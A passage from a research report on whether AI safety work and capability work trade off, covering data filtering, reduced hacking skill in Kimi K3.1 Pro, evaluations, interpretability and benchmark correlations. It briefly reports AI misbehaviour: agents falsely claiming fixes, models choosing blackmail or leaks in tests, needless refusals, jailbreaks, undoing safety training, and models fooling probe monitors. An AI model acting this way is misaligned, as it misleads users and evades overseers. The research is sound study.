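Training safety and capability together may preserve more capability than any of these. Huang and colleagues studied a pipeline that ends with safety training, so no later stage restores the capability lost. DeepSeek said the final stage of R1's training refined both its reasoning and its conduct. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, found that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. InstructGPT also lost less capability once OpenAI mixed ordinary text into the safety training. However, combining the two makes it harder for a lab to tell which part of the training run was for safety.

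### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Fine-tuning trains a model to withhold information it has learned. A lab can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place by removing that information from the training data. The lab can then test directly for variable proportions by training the same model with and without the material and checking whether general ability falls along with dangerous ability.

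In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out training data on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted everything flagged. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

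The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining data so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers removed the questions that models could guess. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

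This is strong evidence against fixed proportions, at least for knowledge that a lab can separate from the rest. The filtering also removed little useful capability. The main loss is probably in biology, since a model that has read almost nothing about dangerous pathogens is presumably less useful to people who develop vaccines. But in a 2021 experiment cited by Ouyang and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues removed documents likely to encourage harmful text, and the resulting model was slightly worse at predicting language.

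The gain in safety was unusually durable. Someone with the weights of an ordinary model can usually undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

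That weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let the model consult a database of sensitive documents when serving trusted users, but not when serving anyone else. The company would then offer two mixes of safety and capability from one set of weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to separate from general ability because it draws on ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The model's ability to exploit software flaws grew steadily with that training, according to an AI-assisted summary (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot attributed the growth to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

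*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights and didn't want an open model to extend what AI can do in hacking. It therefore removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills and measured the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the attempt to reduce those skills. The earlier Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%.

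The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the improvement in hacking since K3 remained. The success rate had risen 57.2 percentage points since K3, and the removal undid 9.5 of them, or 17%. Percentages understate changes near the top of a scale, where each further point is harder to gain. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, correct for this and show that the removal undid about 27% of the rise.

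General ability held up well. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. These scores don't isolate the effect of the removal, because they compare the released model with K3 and with rivals that had different training. The extra post-training may have hidden a loss. Still, any loss was small enough that the model came close to the best on coding.

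So Moonshot could change the mix of general coding and hacking, but apparently only by a modest amount. One reason is that the skill a model uses to find and fix bugs also helps it find bugs to exploit. Another is that Moonshot started from K3, so it couldn't remove what K3 had learned about security during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data from the start of pretraining. A lab that did the same for hacking might change the mix more, but at a greater risk to its model's coding ability.

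K3's results suggest that a wider gap is possible. In tests by the US and British governments, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 did much better on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would contain little of it. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards accidentally filtered a competitor's training data. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may have been weak at hacking for other reasons.

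Moonshot has since published the weights on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so outsiders can now fine-tune the model on the material that Moonshot removed. They would have far less capability to restore than the people who attacked the filtered biology models, because K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of the hacking tasks.

### Models without refusal training

Labs can also train a capable model without training it to refuse. They sometimes do this for testing, as Anthropic does with its helpful-only variants, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

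OpenAI has done the reverse and removed a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company's researchers imitated an attacker by running a little more reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness. The model stopped refusing dangerous requests, and its capabilities did not decline. The researchers used the same method as safety training, with a different reward.

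This is likely because fine-tuning often changes how a model uses its abilities more than the abilities themselves. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, compared fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around the model's existing capabilities. That would also explain why a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most safety training, while the effects of removing knowledge from the training data last much longer.

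Companies also sell such variants. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered security researchers a more "cyber-permissive" model with fewer guardrails than its standard version, but only to the most trusted members of a programme for verified users. Refusals made the standard version less useful to these customers.

Refusal is the easiest part of safety to separate from capability, because a model can refuse or comply without being any better or worse at the task. Following the user's intentions is much harder to separate. A coding agent is both less safe and less useful if it ignores its instructions or reports that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't, so a lab has stronger commercial reasons to train against those faults than to train a model to refuse requests.

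## Do evaluations and interpretability research help labs build stronger models?

Most evaluation and interpretability research doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make that model more or less capable the way safety fine-tuning can. But it can help a lab build a stronger model later if capability researchers reuse the tests, tools or knowledge it produces.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

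In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. They connected models such as GPT-4 to software that let the models run commands on a computer and browse the web, according to *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. The agents attempted 12 tasks, from looking things up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign.

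An evaluation like this needs tasks, tools that let the model act, and a way to grade the results. It also needs elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance, because a tester who sees only a dangerous model's weaker performance may wrongly declare it safe. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that decides what the model sees and what it can do next. GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in one coding test, depending on the scaffold.

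Those scores appear in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which also shows how grading can work without people. OpenAI wanted to track whether models could act autonomously, so it cleaned up an existing benchmark, SWE-bench, in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's fix. The first set failed before the original programmers fixed the problem, and the second passed both before and after. The fix has to pass both sets, and the agent can't see either.

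Labs use evaluation results to decide what they may release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

### Which parts a lab can reuse

A set of tasks with tools and an automatic grader gives a lab most of what it needs for reinforcement learning. *EnvHarness* (2026) shows this with ALFWorld and WebShop, two harmless environments that researchers also use to test agents. One model trained on the original environments and another on modified versions. On tasks that neither had seen, the second did better on three of four measures. A lab could train a model on hacking tasks in the same way.

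Scaffolds are even easier to reuse, since a company can build a good one into its product without any training. But safety testers may not have invented the scaffold. OpenAI ran its tests of GPT-4o with open-source scaffolds that had done well on SWE-bench's public leaderboard, so in that case the safety work borrowed from capability work.

Studies that measure how much a model helps novices are far less useful for training. Reinforcement learning needs scores for very many attempts, and each attempt in such a study takes a person's time. A lab could still use the results to find where its model gives poor advice.

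Once a model has trained on the tasks, its score on them no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar problems. The tasks are therefore not a shared input in the economists' sense, because training on them spoils them as a test. The software that runs and grades them can be reused without this problem, so a lab can keep its test tasks secret and write new ones for training that run on the same software.

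### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified began as a safety evaluation and became a standard measure of progress in coding. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting the results.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82, of 138 reviewed tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, so the best models were already near the ceiling.

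The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of certain tasks or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for about six percentage points of its score. The tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so the leakage looks accidental. It also raises a model's score more than it improves the model's ability to write software.

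The test may also have helped capability research by giving developers a reliable target. This effect is hard to estimate because academic researchers had published the original SWE-bench in 2023, developers were already competing on it, and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve coding anyway. OpenAI's contribution was to remove faulty tasks, which raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 33.2% without changing the model.

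Two cases come closer to deliberate reuse, though neither shows a lab training on its own test of a dangerous capability. The K2 Team's last round of fine-tuning targeted a weakness found in testing, but the test measured ordinary usefulness. Moonshot trained on security tasks, but those tasks may not have come from a safety evaluation.

### Did an evaluation inspire AutoGPT?

Publishing an evaluation can also give outsiders ideas. AutoGPT, a program that uses GPT-4 to set itself tasks, rank them and carry them out, became famous in spring 2023. One participant in an online discussion about AI safety suggested that ARC Evals had inadvertently inspired its developers, who had read about the group's tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The same person thought this had probably sped up the development of such agents by no more than a few weeks, because many others were already building them,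 including users of the toolkit LangChain.

The timing fits the claim but doesn't prove it. OpenAI published the system card in March, and *Fortune* (2023) reported in mid-April that AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, were just a few weeks old. Kinniment and colleagues' full report came out later that year, so only the earlier, shorter account could have had any influence.

Other evidence suggests that the idea was easy to come by. Mowshowitz recounts in *On AutoGPT* that the game designer Toran Bruce Richards created AutoGPT, and that a venture capitalist came up with a similar program and had GPT-4 write the code. The venture capitalist might have read the system card too, but if GPT-4 could write the program for an amateur, someone would soon have thought of it anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence that evaluations speed up capability research, although a report on a less obvious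 technique could have a larger effect.

### What interpretability recovers from a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers at each layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to make the list easier to interpret. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each list x as a weighted sum of only a few of them:

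x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here the d's are features and the w's are how strongly each is active. For Qwen3-8B the dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train their autoencoders to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

so a larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate description.

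To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They can then test the answer by adding the feature to the studied model's activity or subtracting it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, traced stray Chinese in a Qwen model's English answer to a feature for Chinese. Suppressing that feature removed the Chinese text.

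Sparse autoencoders give an incomplete picture of a model. McDougall and colleagues note that they introduce errors, that smaller ones miss some features that larger ones find, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure their quality.

### From induction heads to new architectures

The best-known example of interpretability contributing to capability research dates from 2022 and 2023. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears.

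Other researchers turned this behaviour into a small test for new kinds of model. They wanted to replace the transformer, the standard design, with one that handles long texts with less computation. The designers of the H3 architecture found that earlier models of its type did badly on the induction test and a related test of recall, so they changed their design to fix this. The designers of Mamba, a later architecture, also used an induction test.

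The interpretability work clearly influenced both architectures, but its share of the gain is unknown because they also included changes that made them run faster on chips. Tests of recall existed before the research on induction heads, so the designers might well have found the weakness without that research.

### Using interpretability to fix faults

The Qwen Team used interpretability in training to reduce unwanted language switching. It added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning whenever the features for one language were unusually active in text written in another. The table compares the percentage of answers that switched languages under this method and under reinforcement learning that didn't use the features.

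| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning | With the feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The relative reductions are large, but the fault was already rare, so the penalty improved fewer than one answer in a hundred. For Chinese in the larger model, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain. The average score across seven benchmarks of general ability fell by only 0.2 points for the larger model and 0.3 for the smaller one, though individual scores rose or fell by up to about three points.

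Another experiment used features to choose data for safety training. The Qwen Team looked for safety-related features that its existing examples didn't activate, and had a language model write new examples that did. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 safety examples, either all ordinary or half ordinary and half new. Accuracy, which counts both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, was 71.75% with the ordinary examples and 77.75% with the mixture. The team needed 120,000 ordinary examples to reach 78.75%.

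Attacks succeeded slightly more often after training on the mixture than after training on the ordinary examples (24% against 22%), but needless refusals fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. The model also kept more of its ability in mathematics. On a set of school problems, it scored 79.0% without safety training, 77.0% after training on the mixture and 73.7% after training on the ordinary examples. In this experiment, interpretability mainly reduced the usefulness lost to safety training. The result may not be robust, because the model trained on 120,000 ordinary examples scored 82.6% on the same problems.

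The Qwen Team had less success in using interpretability to improve reasoning directly. It tried adjusting features during reinforcement learning to produce better answers for the model to learn from, but this couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several exact steps. Causing a fault is easier than causing a correct answer, so the team instead used the features to make the model repeat itself endlessly, then trained it on those outputs as examples of what to avoid.

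### Features as a cheap grader

Interpretability can also lower the cost of grading answers that a program can't easily check. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used interpretability to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

First, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled claims made by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT as true or false. The researchers then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust Gemma's weights.

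The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% and preserved performance on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which helped it avoid further mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in an untrained Gemma.

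A lab could have trained its model without probes by asking Gemini to grade every correction. The probes were about 90 times cheaper per graded correction, so in this case interpretability mostly saved money. That could matter a lot in a large training run, where the cost of grading limits what a lab can teach its model. Whether the result counts as safety or capability is partly subjective, because users want truthful answers for reasons of both safety and capability.

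Training on a probe may also make it less reliable, much as training on a test does. A model could learn to change the internal activity that the probe reads without becoming more truthful, and the lab would lose a useful monitor. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by having the probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training.

### Building interpretability in from the start

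Some researchers hope that interpretability can also help with a model's main training run. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to be interpretable and to predict text at the same time. They can trace its output to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to the training data. They report that it is competitive with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

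This is good evidence that a model can be made interpretable without losing much capability, at least at this size. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability saves compute, because the rival models also differed in design and training data. Isolating the effect would require comparing Steerling-8B with a model trained the same way but without the interpretability requirement.

Future gains could be larger. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that a major advance in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses, just as studying the motions of the stars eventually led physicists to laws about all objects. Ngo expects interpretability to draw more capable behaviour out of models, for example by adjusting their internal activity. The Qwen Team's failure with reasoning counts against that example so far, but it is only weak evidence about what a deeper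 theory would make possible.

Ngo also distinguishes research on a model's average performance from research on its worst behaviour. This distinction helps explain why the gains have been small. Language switching affected fewer than 1% of answers, so even a perfect fix could barely raise an average score. A safety team that works on rare, serious failures should therefore help capability research less than one that works on everyday mistakes.

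### What the work costs

Interpretability research can take a lot of compute. For Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity. The project also covered a smaller model and parts of a 27-billion-parameter one, so it used less than 15% as much compute as training all three models did.

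A frontier lab could still run a similar project. The project would take about 1.4% of research compute if it used 15% of the compute for a final training run and such runs made up 9.6% of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the lab devoted 6% of its research compute to safety, the project would use almost a quarter of that share, so it could displace other safety work more than it slowed capability research.

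For the second version, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as for the first, and covered every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The storage figure doesn't measure how much compute the project took. McDougall and colleagues explain that the compute needed to describe many layers together would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, but that more efficient software kept the growth roughly linear. Probes need far less compute, so a lab with little compute can still do useful interpretability research.

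Labs publish little about what evaluation costs before a release, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the same model. If a lab trains a model on D tokens and its tests use T tokens, the tests therefore take a share of roughly

T / (3D)

of the training compute. Suppose a lab gives a model 500 tasks, lets it attempt each one 64 times and allows a million tokens per attempt. That makes 32 billion tokens. For a model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, like the K2 Team's largest, the share is 0.07%. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even a tenfold correction would bring it only to 0.7%. A full programme would run many such tests and repeat them during training. It would cost much more if the testers also fine-tuned the model to draw out its abilities.

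Evaluation may compete with capability research more for engineers than for chips, because capability teams want people with the same skills. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviews of each. In the later audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks.

None of these studies measures a spillover rate, so the table rates only how well the evidence supports each route.

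| Activity | Inputs shared with capability work | Route of spillover | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically graded tests of agents | Models, engineers, task software | Labs train on similar tasks or aim for higher scores | Moderate that it happens; the contribution of safety evaluations is unmeasured |
| Elicitation | Models, scaffolds, engineers | Better scaffolds go into products | Strong that scaffolds raise scores; weak that safety testers invent the best ones |
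| Studies of how much a model helps novices | Models, subject experts | Results reveal weaknesses to fix | No documented case here |
| Publishing evaluation methods | Knowledge of how to build agents | Outsiders copy the idea | Weak; AutoGPT is a disputed case, with an effect of perhaps a few weeks |
| Explaining how models work | Models, research staff | Findings become tests for new architectures | Strong that designers used induction tests; size of the gain unknown |
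| Sparse autoencoders | Models, chips, stored activity | Features help to fix faults and choose training data | Moderate; controlled experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters found small or narrow gains |
| Probes as graders | Models, labelled answers | Cheaper rewards for reinforcement learning | Moderate; one experiment on a 12-billion-parameter model |
| Interpretability built into training | The whole training run | Possibly more efficient training | Weak; comparisons with rival models don't isolate the cause |

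## Do safer models and more capable models tend to be the same models?

Experiments on a single model show the effect of changing one step of training. Comparing many finished models is another way to check whether safety and capability come in fixed proportions. If every lab produced them in the same ratio, ranking the models by capability would give the same order as ranking them by safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of this kind. The term means passing off gains in capability as progress on safety.

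### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. That sum is the model's capability score:

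capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here the z's are a model's rescaled results and the w's are the weights. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then (without ties)

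ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in order of capability, except that the first two are swapped and so are the last two. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and ρ is 0.8.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They also calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

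### What rose with capability and what fell

The table gives some of the results for chat models. Higher scores always mean greater safety, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
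| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
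| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. They warned against relying on that distinction without measuring whether a benchmark tracks capability, because plausible arguments had often been a poor guide to the results.

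Small changes in a test can reverse the answer. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the model should say that it can't tell, and questions whose text contains the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a weak negative correlation with capability (−0.37), but scores on the others had a strong positive correlation (0.77), presumably because those questions mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second kind of question as a measure of safety.

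In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

### What a correlation can show

Scores on a safety benchmark may rise with capability because the benchmark itself measures capability. GPQA, for example, appears in the table because researchers use its questions in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Huang and colleagues used the same questions to measure the capability lost in safety training.

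Ren and colleagues found a clear case of this in tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

averaged over levels of confidence, with lower scores being better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, while another is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475, and the second model looks five times better only because it knows more. Across chat models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

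Capability can also produce real safety, because a model that understands its instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should leave problems like these mistakes to the normal growth of models and work on those that growth won't solve. In the earlier calculation, u is already high for problems that growth solves, so safety compute has less to add.

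Safety and capability scores may also rise together because a rich lab can afford both a larger training run and a larger safety team. Its models would then score well on both kinds of test even if neither kind of work helped the other. But Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 with capability even among base models, which have had no chat or safety training. Spending on safety training can't explain that figure, though it may explain part of the increase to 0.81 among chat models.

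None of these explanations implies fixed proportions, because a comparison of finished models covers only the mixes that labs have chosen to make. If every farmer kept sheep of breed A, meat and wool would be perfectly correlated across farms, but any farmer could still change the ratio by switching to breed B. The biology result in the table is a real example. More capable models tended to have more dangerous knowledge, with a correlation of −0.88, yet O'Brien and colleagues came close to making a capable model without that knowledge. They filtered the training data, with no apparent loss of general ability.

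Low and negative correlations are more informative than high ones. If all labs produced good conduct and capability in one fixed ratio, the correlation between them would be 1, apart from measurement error. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence against a common ratio, unless the tests are too noisy to detect one. Each lab could still have its own fixed ratio, which only comparisons within a lab can test.

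### Results from newer models

Ren and colleagues' models are now old, and later studies have mostly found weak links between capability and safe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents choose dangerous actions, measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It reported a correlation of about 0.10 between that rating and safety. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same rating to measure alignment, and found a correlation of 0.62 with their capability score.

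*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful update. It compares models' capability, measured with GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with two kinds of conduct. One test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The other test used three published jailbreaks to make 50 forbidden requests.

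| Conduct tested | Correlation with capability, 21 models from 2024–25 | After adding newer models (40 or 41 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Both correlations moved toward more capable models being safer, but the 95% interval for each difference includes zero, so the change could be chance. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks also looks better than it did in 2024, when Ren and colleagues found values between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of attack. This may be because leading labs have since put more work into resisting jailbreaks, or because the two studies used different attacks and measures of capability.

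Noise can't easily explain the correlation of −0.16 between conduct and capability on the test of blackmail and leaks. The two halves of that test correlated at 0.70, so by the standard formulas the whole test has a reliability of 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70), or about 0.82. If the true correlation between conduct and capability were 1, and capability were measured perfectly, noise in the test would lower the observed correlation only to about √0.82, or 0.91.

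Small samples are a bigger problem. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine safety benchmarks that don't simply track capability. Many of them barely correlated with one another, although the three jailbreak tests correlated closely. So a lab could improve its models' resistance to jailbreaks and learn very little about whether they flatter users or seek power.

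### Labs with similar models

Models from different labs can be about equally capable but differ greatly in how safely they behave. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each. Once they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and about 57% in jailbreaks. These are rough estimates from few models, and the knowledge tests used to measure capability may miss differences in how skilled the models are as agents.

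Another of their tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of each harmful, multi-step task an agent completes. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large had similar GPQA scores (46.9% and 44.0%), but Nova Pro met 25% of the criteria for completing the tasks, while Mistral Large met 76%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size, also had similar GPQA scores (46.7% and 50.0%), but they met 22% and 61% of the criteria, respectively.

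The Meta pair is evidence against a ratio fixed within each lab. Wang and colleagues' correlations, calculated separately for six developers, are too. They differed in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, which may be partly why the weak Llama 3.1 8B had the best score. Mistral Large did better than Nova Pro at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output (0.81 against 0.60), so neither model is safer in every respect.

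The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what the companies do. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
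|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three top-ranked companies also make the strongest public models, which fits the idea that rich labs spend more on both safety and capability. But their grades differ, most of all in governance, where Anthropic got a B and Google DeepMind a C−. Safety practices can also change within months, since a company can rewrite a policy much faster than it can change its capability ranking. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

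Companies with better safety practices don't always have better-behaved models either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on "current harms", the area that relies most on tests of models, although both got an F for assessing risks and Meta got a D+.

### How far to trust the grades

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, can't verify companies' claims, and has too little information to grade how well they protect their models' weights. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Each panel member also decided how much each indicator counted within its area, so another panel could have ranked the companies differently.

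A company can lead the ranking while its own standards fall. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

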